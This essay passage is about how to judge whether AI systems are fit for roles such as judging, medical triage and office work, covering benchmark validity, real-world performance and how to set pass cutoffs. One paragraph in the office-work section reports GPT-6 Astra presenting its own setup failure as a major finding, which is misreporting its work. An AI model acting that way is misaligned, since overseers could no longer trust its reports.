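Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, ran each version 25 times with GPT-5. It chose the law that the researchers considered correct in all 200 runs, while the judges did so 52% of the time. Posner and Saran keep Klerman and Spamann's definition of an error, which is any departure from the law. Their detailed figures show where the judges departed from it:

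| Court | Judges who chose the "correct" law | GPT-5 runs that did |
|---|---|---|
| Wyoming (fixed rule) | 10 of 13 (77%) | 100 of 100 |
| South Dakota (flexible standard) | 22 of 48 (46%) | 100 of 100 |
| Both | 32 of 61 (52%) | 200 of 200 |

The judges' score is so low mainly because of South Dakota, which accounts for 26 of their 29 departures. The answer key is also most doubtful there. Under the standard, judges should consider several connections, including where the injury happened, and Posner and Saran aren't sure that choosing the law of the accident state is wrong. Under Wyoming's rule, where the answer is much clearer, GPT-5 still did better, but by 23 points instead of 48, and only 13 judges took part.

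Posner and Saran also tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which scored 100%, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which scored 50%. GPT-4.1 was perfectly consistent, getting every South Dakota case right and every Wyoming case wrong, apparently because it always applied the law of the state where both people lived. If the test had contained only South Dakota cases, GPT-4.1 would have matched GPT-5's perfect score without being able to tell one court's law from another's.

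### Whether departing from a rule is an error

Legal realists have argued since the early twentieth century that judges don't simply apply rules, and that they sometimes depart from them for good reasons. The car accident case may be an example. If the judges had followed the law as the researchers understood it, 46% would have applied the damages cap, but only 31% did. Many American judges consider such caps unjust. Fourteen state supreme courts have struck them down, and the Kansas court did so in 2019, after the experiment. A judge who uses a flexible standard to fully compensate a badly injured woman may be using it as intended. Posner and Saran acknowledge that the sample is too small to confirm that this was the judges' motive.

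But many of the departures look like ordinary mistakes. In 14 of the 26 South Dakota departures, the judge reasoned from where the parties lived after the accident, although the legal test is where they lived when it happened. The judges had 50 minutes and no clerks, so they may do better in real cases. Even a well-meant departure harms the other side. Without the cap, the driver would have to pay roughly half of the $750,000 himself, and people who plan around the written law can't foresee which judge will set it aside. The 52% figure doesn't separate these mistakes from what may have been legitimate uses of discretion.

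A different answer key would also change GPT-5's score. Suppose the correct answer were whatever most judges chose for each combination of court and accident location. When the court was in South Dakota and the accident in Nebraska, 17 of 23 judges chose Nebraska law, while GPT-5 always chose Kansas law. It agreed with the majority in the other three combinations, so it would score 75% instead of 100% on the same 200 answers. With a 90% cutoff, GPT-5 would pass under the original key but fail under the one based on the judges' majority.

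*Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026) uses the judges' average as its answer key for criminal sentences, on the grounds that nobody knows the correct sentence. Every model it tested came closer to that average than the judges did. This is good evidence of consistency but weaker evidence of accuracy. If three judges would give a defendant two, four and six years, a model that gives four years gets a perfect score. If all three are too harsh on defendants of that kind, the model gets credit for being just as harsh.

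The comparison with students raises a further doubt about the first key. If following precedent is the measure of a good judge, law students did better than federal judges in the war crimes case. The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* reports that Posner asked a lecture audience, "Would you want law students to be judges?" On Cronbach and Meehl's account, the students' result is a reason for caution, because either experience makes judges worse or the score measures something other than skill at judging.

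Different instructions can stop models from following rules strictly, but they don't seem to make models weigh rules against justice as people do. *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence* (Katz and Zamir, 2026) reports six experiments based on short case descriptions, which compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with laypeople and legal professionals, including judges, across about 50,000 decisions. People balanced the legal rule against what seemed just in the circumstances. Models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law, and disregarded the law when told to do justice. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents made little difference. Prompts to consider sympathy for the parties, or to predict what a judge would do, made the models somewhat less rigid, but still far more rigid than people.

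Developers have since released stronger models, which may be better at balancing the two, but GPT-5's perfect score isn't evidence that they are. Some of the older models in the car accident experiment avoided the damages cap much as the judges did, and GPT-5 never did. On a test that rewards strict rule-following, this change would raise the score whether or not it made the model a better judge.

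A court could partly solve this problem by defining the role more narrowly. If the job is to apply fixed rules to agreed facts, GPT-5's results in the Wyoming cases are directly relevant, though the court would want many more rules and cases. If the job includes deciding when a rule would produce an injustice, the results don't measure that ability, and a higher score might count against the system.

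### Exams built for people

Licensing exams seem to avoid these disputes, since professions have already agreed to rely on them. AI models have done very well on the US medical exam and the Delhi judicial exam. Posner and Saran cite Fernandes and colleagues (2025), who found that with additional training, even small models, such as an eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, could approach human performance on bar exam questions. Hardly anyone would let that model represent a client, although the same performance would be a good reason to let a law graduate practice.

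A person taking a medical exam has many abilities that the exam doesn't test. Someone who can choose the right drug for a written case can almost always remember how a conversation began, notice that the patient is a small child, and give the same answer if a colleague rephrases the question. Examiners have little reason to test these abilities, because nearly all candidates have them and the questions wouldn't separate good candidates from bad ones. The exam works for people because those who have the tested ability usually have the others too, but an AI model may have the tested ability without the others.

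Bean and colleagues note that human exams rarely repeat a question in several phrasings, although small changes in wording can alter a language model's answers. They also note that the AIME, a math competition for high school students, bans calculators, so its problems use numbers that make the arithmetic easy. A high score didn't show that a model could solve the same problems with larger numbers. The strongest current models may have overcome both weaknesses, but their scores on the original exams can't establish that.

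Suppose that 95% of the people who pass a medical exam also recognize when they lack a fact they need for a diagnosis, but only 60% of the AI models that pass do. Even if the two groups had identical exam scores, 5% of the people who passed would lack this ability, compared with 40% of the models. A licensing board could estimate the figure for people from decades of experience with human doctors, but that experience would not help it estimate the figure for models.

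Examiners could also test the abilities a benchmark leaves out. They could rephrase every question, remove an essential fact from some of them, or change a patient's sex where it should make no difference. This is easier with machines than with people, because a judge who has decided a case can't come to it fresh again. Posner and Saran ran each version of their case 25 times. Some researchers are already designing broader tests. Katz, for example, proposes evaluating legal decisions on accuracy, consistency, bias, sensitivity and persuasiveness, according to Bar-Ilan University's *AI and the Law*.

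This reply is a good one for any ability that someone can name and score, where the problem lies with particular exams and not with testing itself. It is weaker for abilities that nobody has thought to list. Examiners have never needed a full list of the abilities that human candidates share, and a list based on one model's failures may miss the next model's. Adding more benchmarks doesn't necessarily help. Kearns points out that many measurements together can be more accurate than any one of them, but this works for errors that differ from test to test, not for an ability that all the tests omit.

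A broader test also needs an answer key, so it can't settle whether a judge should have applied the damages cap. Some abilities are also hard to test on paper. A written case contains the facts its author chose to include, while a frightened patient may leave out the most important symptom unless someone asks the right question.

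## Whether test performance carries over to real use

The second premise is that a system's test performance carries over well enough to the setting where it will work. A triage program may sort written patient descriptions as well as a senior nurse does and still do badly in a waiting room. This is separate from construct validity, because an exam can measure clinical knowledge accurately even if a system that passes can't apply that knowledge to a patient who describes a heart attack as indigestion.

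### What changes after the test

In the hypothetical triage benchmark, the program agrees with senior nurses on 91% of 500 patients. That average depends on the mix of cases. If the designers collected equal numbers of patients at each urgency level, emergencies make up a much larger share of the test than of an ordinary night's arrivals. A lender has the same problem if it tests a program on loans from good years and then uses it in a recession.

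The information is also worse in real use than on a test. In an emergency department, the blood pressure reading may be missing and the list of medications may be a year old. The person supplying the facts may be confused, embarrassed or in a hurry. In court, the parties supply the facts, and each side has reasons to leave some out.

Unlike a test question, a patient's visit continues after the system has answered. A nurse may disregard the recommendation, or the patient may give up and go home. Staff can also correct a mistake that the benchmark would have counted as final, as when a nurse sees a waiting patient turn gray and moves them up the queue. Because results can be better or worse than on the test, an institution has to measure how the system performs in real use and can't rely on subtracting a few points from the score.

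### Members of the public using language models

A randomized trial in the United Kingdom measured how much LLMs' performance changes when ordinary people supply the information (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*). The trial recruited 1,298 adults and asked them to imagine themselves in medical scenarios. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios, including one about a student who gets a sudden, severe headache at the movies. They revised each scenario until they agreed on the best of five courses of action, which ranged from staying home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors then listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms.

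The researchers randomly assigned participants to a control group or to one of three language models, OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. The control group could use whatever they would normally use at home, mostly internet searches or their own knowledge. Participants chose a course of action and listed the conditions they had considered. Each participant did at most two scenarios, and each group produced 600 responses. The researchers also gave the complete scenarios directly to the models, 60 times each.

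| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking with a participant | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Participant lists one in the final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |
| Model alone picks the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| Participant using the model picks it | under 44.2% | under 44.2% | under 44.2% |

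The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of participants using a model. If a third of the participants using a model succeeded, about 47% of the control group would have. The groups did about equally well at choosing a course of action, with about 43% of all responses correct, compared with 20% for random guessing.

The table shows two separate losses. The models mentioned a relevant condition much less often in conversation than when they read the full scenario, partly because they had less information. When Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, they found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information, and participants added symptoms later in only 7 of those. The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One got advice to lie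 down in a dark room, and the other got the correct advice to seek emergency care.

The other loss came after the models had answered. They suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34% were correct. Participants were barely better than chance at picking out the correct ones, since 38.7% of the conditions in their final answers were correct.

The participants made the final choice, so this trial tested advisory use. If a model had decision authority, people couldn't ignore its correct suggestions, but it would still depend on what they told it. The models' accuracy fell from about 95% to about 69% when they had to get the facts from a person, even though an answer counted as correct if it mentioned one relevant condition among several.

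### Whether exam scores predicted the difference

A hospital could adjust for a predictable drop in performance. If every model did 30 points worse with patients than on an exam, for example, it could set its cutoff 30 points higher. To test whether exam scores could be used this way, Bean and colleagues gave the same three models 236 licensing-exam questions about the conditions in their scenarios. They compared the exam score with the participants' results for each of the 30 combinations of model and scenario.

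Exam scores and participants' success rates were largely uncorrelated. The models usually reached the human pass mark of 60%, but in several combinations the model scored above 80% on the exam questions while participants succeeded less than 20% of the time. Raising the pass mark to 80% would not have excluded these combinations. Thirty combinations from three models are too few to rule out a weak relationship, but a cutoff is useful only if the relationship is fairly strong.

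Researchers often try to make benchmarks more realistic by having a second language model play the patient. Bean and colleagues did this in 300 simulated conversations. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, far more often than real participants did. Their results also varied much less. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose a wrong one. With GPT-4o, when simulated patients did 10 points better on one scenario than on another at choosing a course of action, real participants did only about 3 points better. The simulated results did not predict how well real participants named conditions.

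The trial has limits that matter for a licensing decision. The participants were acting, so they had no real symptoms to describe and faced no consequences for choosing badly. The scenarios mostly involved common conditions. The data date from August to October 2024, and developers have since released much stronger models. A model that asked better questions could get much of the missing information, and one that gave a single clear recommendation might be easier to follow. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but think it unclear whether real users would benefit or the gap between benchmark scores and real use would widen.

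### ChatGPT Health and emergencies

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for medical questions, in January 2026. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it soon afterwards in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. Clinicians wrote 60 cases covering 21 areas of medicine, and the researchers presented each case under 16 conditions, which gave 960 responses. Three physicians had independently assigned each case to one of four levels: non-urgent, semi-urgent, urgent or emergency.

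ChatGPT Health did well on the two middle levels of urgency, according to *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*, a summary from the American Academy of Family Physicians. But it overrated the urgency of 65% of the non-urgent cases and underrated the urgency of 52% of the emergencies. It recognized classic emergencies such as stroke and severe allergic reactions. The emergencies it underrated included diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, and early respiratory failure.

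Suppose a system with this pattern gets 85% of the middle cases, 35% of the non-urgent cases and 48% of the emergencies right. On a benchmark where each extreme makes up a tenth of the cases, it scores 76%. In a clinic where half of the patients are non-urgent and 5% are emergencies, it's right 58% of the time. With a cutoff of 70%, it would pass on the benchmark's mix of cases and fail on the clinic's, even though its accuracy on each type of case is the same. The hospital couldn't tell from either average that the system misses about half of the emergencies.

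According to epocrates' *ChatGPT under-triages high‑risk emergencies in structured evaluation* (2026), the odds of a less urgent recommendation were 11.7 times as high when the case description played down the symptoms, enough to turn a 5% chance into about 38%. Real patients and their families often play symptoms down, so a benchmark made up of neutral descriptions would miss this weakness. The researchers found no significant effect of the patient's race or gender. Digital Health's *ChatGPT Health fails to flag over 50% of medical emergencies* (2026) notes that messages directing suicidal users to crisis services appeared inconsistently, sometimes in lower-risk cases but not in higher-risk ones.

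This was still a test on paper, so it shows that a widely available product could fail a more demanding test of triage, but not how often it misdirects real patients. The researchers designed it as a stress test, so its emergencies may be harder to recognize than typical ones, and the 52% isn't an estimate for everyone who consults the chatbot with an emergency. A real user might also mention a missing symptom when asked follow-up questions, or might leave it out, as many of Bean's participants did. OpenAI can change the model behind ChatGPT Health without changing the product's name, so the figures apply only to the product as it was in early 2026.

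### The Epic sepsis model

A much older kind of program, used on real hospital wards, predicts sepsis, a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs. Early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, whose records software more than half of US hospitals use, offered a model that estimated each patient's risk of developing sepsis. Epic reported an area under the curve of 76% to 83%. This is the same kind of ranking score as the 78% in the credit example, and a coin flip would get 50%.

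In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of hospitals were already using, on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan. It scored 63%. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays, but the model raised an alert in nearly one in five, and only 12% of the alerts were correct. Jercich, in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, reports that it also missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis.

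The two scores differ mainly because Epic and the Michigan researchers counted different things. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset from when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model could therefore get credit for predicting sepsis that a doctor had already recognized. Wong and colleagues used a clinical definition and excluded predictions made after a clinician had intervened. Epic disputed their study. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but that its definition wasn't the one that matters to patients. Some of the 13-to-20-point drop therefore comes from the difference in definitions, which is a problem of construct validity, and the study doesn't show how much of the drop would remain under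 a shared definition.

The model's score also varied by location. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* reports a range from 47%, slightly worse than a coin flip, to 83% across several outside evaluations. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital that relied on another hospital's result could have been badly misled, even if the other hospital had measured it perfectly.

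Epic released a second version in November 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that Epic adopted a clinical definition of sepsis and that each hospital's copy is now trained on that hospital's own patients. The new version does much better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* covers 227,091 hospital stays in four US health systems and reports scores of 82% to 92%. But results still varied widely between institutions, and most alerts were still false.

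A model can rank patients well by their risk of sepsis and still produce mostly false alerts, because few patients have sepsis. Suppose it detects 80% of patients with sepsis and wrongly flags 15% of those without it. If half of the patients in a test had sepsis, 84% of its alerts would be correct. On wards where 5% of patients have sepsis, 1,000 patients would produce 40 correct alerts and about 143 false ones, so only 22% would be correct. Staff who learn that nearly four in five alerts are false may start to ignore them, in which case the model's good ranking wouldn't help patients.

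### A benchmark tie and a gap at work

Current models show a similar mismatch in office work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single index. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra were roughly tied at the top. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave these two and four other models tasks from Epoch's own work and graded the results by hand against the standard for employees. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. None of the six models met the standard on any task.

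Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an earlier round of 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and the planning of experiments. Each model got about as much background as a new employee, along with its own workspace and Google account, and had one attempt with no human help. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra tied for the lead with an average of 65%, although GPT-6 Astra was three points ahead on the index (169 to 166). A month later, models that tied on the index performed very differently on work tasks.

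A model that scores 65% on a benchmark may not be able to do 65% of the job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, report that a supervisor would have rejected or revised every output if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as a major finding about the models it was testing. Most benchmark questions come with the setup already done, so a model can't make this mistake on them.

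Epoch's tasks are few and come from one unusual workplace. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first on 206 professional tasks in fields such as finance, law and chip design, but found it weak at software engineering. An employer choosing between the two models would learn more from testing them on its own tasks than from either ranking.

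### Where performance has held up

Test results sometimes carry over to real use. Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Claude Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. The test used the same kind of request, the same style and the same standard as the job, so performance was unlikely to differ much between the two.

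Breast cancer screening provides evidence on a much larger scale. Hernström and colleagues (2025) reported results for about 106,000 women in MASAI, a randomized trial in Sweden. Software rated the risk on each mammogram, sent high-risk scans to two radiologists and the rest to one, and marked suspicious areas. Under standard practice, two radiologists read every scan. The AI-supported group had 6.4 detected cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, with almost the same rate of false alarms and 44% less reading work. Mammograms suit this kind of software well because clinics take them in a standard way and the patient doesn't have to describe anything. Radiologists still decided which women to call back, but the software's risk rating determined whether a second radiologist read the scan.

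Language models have also helped in practice when a professional supplied the facts. Korom and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Clinicians whose records system included warnings from GPT-4o made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than clinicians without them. Some of the researchers worked at OpenAI, and the study found no significant difference in how patients felt afterwards. GPT-4o was also one of the models in the British trial, where it didn't help. The clinicians in Nairobi knew what to examine and record, and could recognize a bad suggestion.

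Even trained professionals don't always do better with AI. Bean and colleagues cite an experiment in which radiologists read chest X-rays no better with AI than without it, and did worse than the AI alone. Keeping a person in charge lost some of the accuracy the system had shown in testing. A hospital can't assume that human involvement will always help, or that the system will do as well alone as it did on the exam.

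### What a field trial adds

A field trial tests a system on cases as they arrive, described by whoever would describe them in normal use. If researchers assign cases at random, they can also learn whether the system changes what happens to people, such as how many patients die or return within a week. A benchmark can only show whether the system's answers match the answer key. *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, a physician's commentary on the British trial and the ChatGPT Health test, calls real-world triage the "litmus test" for diagnostic AI that deals directly with patients.

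A lender's records don't show whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. To find out, the lender can run a field trial in which it approves a small random share of the applicants its program would refuse and tracks how many repay. It will lose money on some of these loans.

Even a large trial provides little information about rare disasters. If a system handles n cases without a fatal error, researchers can be 95% confident only that the true rate is below about 3/n. After 1,000 cases without a fatal error, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 1,000, which would mean up to 150 deaths a year in an emergency department with 50,000 annual visits. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 would take about 300,000 cases without a fatal error. For errors this rare, a benchmark with hundreds of dangerous cases, chosen deliberately, can reveal more than a trial that includes few such patients.

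A trial result also may not hold at other hospitals or for later versions of the system. The first Epic model's scores varied from hospital to hospital, and a vendor may replace a language model several times before a long trial ends. Hospitals have good reason to begin with a pilot in which a nurse checks every recommendation, but such a pilot measures how well the nurse and the program do together. If the hospital then lets the program place patients in the queue by itself, it's using a system it hasn't tested.

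## Where to set the cutoff

Suppose a hospital has a triage test that measures the right skill and predicts how a program will do with the hospital's own patients. The hospital still has to decide what score is good enough, which is the third premise. If the test shows that a program misjudges 9% of patients, no amount of data can establish that this rate is acceptable. That depends on how much harm the errors do, what the program saves, and how often nurses misjudge patients.

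### How testing bodies choose a pass mark

Licensing bodies for human professions have faced this problem for decades. For multiple-choice exams, they routinely use versions of a method that William Angoff described in 1971. HumRRO's *Standard Setting for High Stakes Exams*, a guide from an organization that runs these exercises, sets out roughly the following steps:

1. A panel of experienced practitioners takes the exam.
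2. The panel describes a borderline candidate, someone only just good enough to hold the license.
3. For each question, every expert estimates the probability that the borderline candidate would answer correctly.
4. The experts compare estimates, see how real candidates did, and then revise their own figures independently.
5. An analyst adds up each expert's probabilities, averages the totals, and recommends the result to the licensing body, which makes the final choice.

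On a three-question test, one expert might estimate the borderline candidate's chances of answering each question correctly at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5, which add up to 2.1 expected correct answers, or 70%. A stricter colleague's estimates add up to 2.4 (80%), and a more lenient one's to 1.8 (60%). The panel's cutoff is the average, 70%.

Shepard warned in *Standard Setting Issues and Methods* (1980) that these averages can hide wide disagreement among the experts. Different methods also produce different cutoffs. In the Nedelsky method, experts cross out the options that a borderline candidate would recognize as wrong and assume that the candidate guesses among the rest. In the Ebel method, they first sort the questions by relevance and difficulty. In a comparison Shepard cites, the Nedelsky cutoff failed 23% of general surgery candidates and a version of the Ebel cutoff failed 46%. Some examiners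 choose a method for its results. The committee for the US landscape architecture exam switched from Angoff to Nedelsky because state boards expected more candidates to pass.

In the contrasting groups method, teachers or supervisors judge people instead of test questions. They name some people they know to be competent and others they know are not. Both groups take the test, and the cutoff is set at the score that separates them with the fewest mistakes. The result depends heavily on whom the supervisors consider incompetent. In New Jersey, teachers sorted eleventh-graders this way, and the two groups' scores overlapped so much that the calculated cutoff passed everyone, possibly because the weakest students had already dropped out.

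More technical methods calculate the cutoff from later results, such as a doctor's performance in practice. But someone must first decide how good that performance has to be, so these methods only move the judgment from the test to the outcome. Shepard concludes that every method rests on judgment and that better techniques won't change this.

Gene Glass argued in 1978 that cutoffs were arbitrary and that educators should find other ways to interpret scores. James Popham replied that people can make a judgment carefully even if they can't prove it correct, and several researchers added that a flawed cutoff is better than none. Shepard accepts that last point only if someone has to make a pass-fail decision anyway and the benefits outweigh the mistakes. A medical board must either license a doctor or not, but a hospital can also use a triage program for advice only, so it has less need to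 act on a doubtful cutoff.

Both methods are harder to apply to AI. The experts on an Angoff panel have worked with nurses who were barely good enough, but they have no comparable experience with programs. A program might also earn its 70% on questions that a borderline nurse would miss, while missing some that the nurse would find easy. To use contrasting groups, a hospital would need several programs that it already knew, from their work, to be fit or unfit, and it won't have any when a role first opens to AI.

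### The break-even error rate

An institution can make its judgment explicit by estimating costs. Let h be the share of cases that people get wrong, m the share that the machine gets wrong, L the cost of one error, and s the amount the machine saves per case. Errors cost hL per case on average when people decide and mL when the machine does. The machine is worth using if its additional errors cost less than it saves:

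mL − hL < s

Dividing by L and rearranging gives the break-even condition:

m < h + s/L

Suppose people get 8% of cases wrong, the machine saves $40 per case, and each error costs $2,000. Then s/L is 40/2,000, or 2%, and the machine breaks even at an error rate of 10%. Over 1,000 cases, a machine at that rate makes 20 more errors than people would. Those errors cost $40,000, which is what the machine saves.

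The cutoff changes with the stakes, even if people's error rate and the saving stay the same:

| Cost of one error (L) | s/L | Break-even error rate | Cutoff as a test score |
|---|---|---|---|
| $400 | 10% | 18% | 82% |
| $2,000 | 2% | 10% | 90% |
| $20,000 | 0.2% | 8.2% | 91.8% |
| $1,000,000 | 0.004% | 8.004% | 91.996% |

As errors become more expensive, the break-even rate approaches the human error rate, because a $40 saving covers fewer additional errors. If the machine saves nothing, the formula gives Volokh's rule that a program must do at least as well as the average performer. If the machine costs more than people do, perhaps because someone has to check its work, s is negative and the machine has to be more accurate than people. If it cost $40 more per case and each error cost $2,000, it would have to get fewer than 6% of cases wrong.

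The institution that estimates L may bear only part of it. Suppose that wrongly refusing a loan costs the lender $500 in lost profit and the applicant $1,500. The lender will accept an error rate of up to 16% if it counts only its own loss, but only up to 10% if it also counts the applicant's. Some people would deny that a hospital's savings can ever justify more harm to its patients. They would set s to zero and allow the machine an error rate of at most 8%, however much money it saved.

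The formula also treats all errors as equally harmful, which they rarely are. And h has to describe what would happen without the machine. If nobody would otherwise examine the patient, the alternative is no diagnosis, and a system that is worse than a specialist may still be much better than that.

### Measurement error near the cutoff

A test doesn't reveal a system's true error rate, only its error rate on a sample of cases. For a large enough sample, an approximate 95% interval for the true rate is

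observed rate ± 1.96 × √(observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / number of cases)

If a system gets 45 of 500 cases wrong, its observed error rate is 9%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 6.5% to 11.5%. The break-even rate of 10% is well inside that interval, so the hospital can't tell from this test whether the system is good enough. At the same observed rate, it would need about 3,150 cases to bring the top of the interval down to 10%. Shepard likewise notes that people just above and just below a cutoff are virtually indistinguishable.

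The hospital therefore also needs a rule for uncertain results. Under a simple rule, a system passes if its observed error rate is below 10%, which allows 49 errors in 500 cases. Under a strict rule, the whole interval has to be below 10%, which allows about 37. The table shows the approximate chance that a system passes under each rule:

| True error rate | Simple rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
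| 12% (unfit) | 7% | under 1% |
| 11% (unfit) | 22% | under 1% |
| 9% (fit) | 76% | 12% |
| 8% (fit) | 94% | 35% |
| 7% (fit) | 99% | 68% |
| 6% (fit) | over 99% | 92% |

The strict rule prevents nearly all false passes but creates many false fails. Suppose 100 systems apply, of which 80 are unfit, with a true error rate of 11%, and 20 are fit, with a rate of 8%. The simple rule admits about 19 fit systems and 17 unfit ones, so nearly half of those it admits are unfit. The strict rule admits about 7 fit systems and probably no unfit ones.

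The simple rule does better here if only money counts. With the costs above, an unfit system at 11% costs $20 more per case than people do, while a fit one at 8% costs $40 less. If every admitted system handles the same number of cases, the additional fit systems save more than the unfit ones lose.

The argument for the strict rule depends on what this calculation leaves out. The hospital collects the savings, but patients suffer most of the harm. A system may also do much worse with real patients than on the test, and the hospital may not notice for years. A rejected developer can come back with a larger test, so a false fail may only delay a good system, as long as the developer can't retake the same test until it passes by luck. The strict rule also gives developers a reason to pay for larger tests. With 5,000 cases, a system with a true rate of 9% would pass about two-thirds of the time,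 and one with a rate of 8% would almost always pass.

The simple rule is probably good enough if an error would only annoy someone and the institution would soon discover it. The strict rule is much easier to defend for a system that decides which patients wait.

### Rare errors and the rule of three

For very serious errors, the acceptable rate may be so low that a good system makes none during the test. The interval formula then fails, because an observed rate of zero gives an interval of zero width. The rule of three applies instead and gives a bound of 3/n, as it did for fatal errors in field trials.

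If a system's true error rate is p, the probability that it gets n independent cases right in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this probability falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. A perfect result on a benchmark of 500 cases is compatible with an error rate of 6 in 1,000. To show that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 cases without an error.

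One error in those 30,000 cases would raise the bound to about 1.6 in 10,000, and the developer would need roughly 47,000 cases in total, with no further errors, to bring it back to 1 in 10,000. Even a system with a true error rate of 1 in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 cases without an error.

The break-even formula can require tests of this size. Suppose people make a catastrophic error in 1 of every 10,000 cases, each error costs $1 million, and the machine saves $40 per case. The break-even error rate for the machine is then 1.4 in 10,000, and showing that the machine meets it takes about 21,000 cases without a catastrophic error.

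The cases also have to be independent and typical of the work. Thirty rewordings of each of 1,000 patient descriptions don't count as 30,000 cases, because a system that misunderstands a description will probably get most of the rewordings of that description wrong. And if a system always misses one rare disease, testing it on 30,000 patients without that disease won't reveal the problem.

### The IDx-DR trial

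A cutoff has already helped put an AI system into autonomous use in medicine. Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the retina that can blind people with diabetes. Doctors can treat it if they find it early, but fewer than half of Americans with diabetes get eye exams on the recommended schedule. IDx-DR screens for the disease using photographs that clinic staff take of the back of the eye, and no doctor has to review the photographs. It either refers the patient to an eye specialist or recommends another screening in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

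*Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system* (Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues, 2018) reports the trial that led to the system's authorization. In 2017 the researchers enrolled 900 adults with diabetes but no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy at 10 primary care practices. The system had to identify patients with more than mild disease from photographs taken by staff who had no experience with eye imaging and received four hours of training. Professional photographers then took wider and more detailed images, which three expert readers at a center in Wisconsin graded without seeing the system's results.

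The trial measured sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease whom the system flags, and specificity, the share of patients without it whom the system clears. Before the trial, the researchers set goals of 85% for sensitivity and 82.5% for specificity after consulting the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US regulator of medical devices. A separate firm locked the system and kept the company away from it until the trial ended, so nobody could adjust it to fit the results.

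The researchers could fully analyze 819 patients. The system flagged 173 of the 198 who had more than mild disease and cleared 556 of the 621 who didn't. After statistical adjustment, sensitivity was 87.2% (95% interval 81.8% to 91.2%) and specificity was 90.7% (88.3% to 92.7%), both above their goals.

The confidence interval for sensitivity extends below 85%, however, so the system would have failed a rule requiring the whole interval to be above that level. The trial's statistical test used lower thresholds. The researchers had to show with confidence that sensitivity was above 75% and specificity above 77.5%, and they did. Five more missed patients would have brought the observed sensitivity below 85%. With a sensitivity of 87.2%, meeting the stricter rule would have required about 900 patients with the disease instead of 198. Abràmoff and colleagues write that the levels reflected regulatory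 requirements and the number of patients they expected to enroll, so practical limits on the trial helped determine the cutoff.

They also checked how much the missing data could matter, since 40 patients had no complete grading from the experts. If the system had been wrong about all 40, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the goal but still above the 75% line. The system did much better on patients whose disease threatened their sight, flagging 37 of 38.

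Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies using the same grading scale, which found sensitivities of 33%, 34% and 73% for ophthalmologists examining eyes directly. These doctors didn't examine the patients in the trial, so this is weaker evidence than a direct comparison. The company paid for the trial, and Abràmoff was a director and shareholder.

On April 11, 2018, the FDA authorized IDx-DR, its first authorization of an autonomous diagnostic AI in any field of medicine. The decision summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *IDx-DR*, limits the system to adults with diabetes and no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and to photographs from one model of camera. The maker must train operators, publish the system's accuracy with confidence intervals, and have a protocol for deciding when a software change is large enough to require a new submission to the FDA.

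### What later studies found

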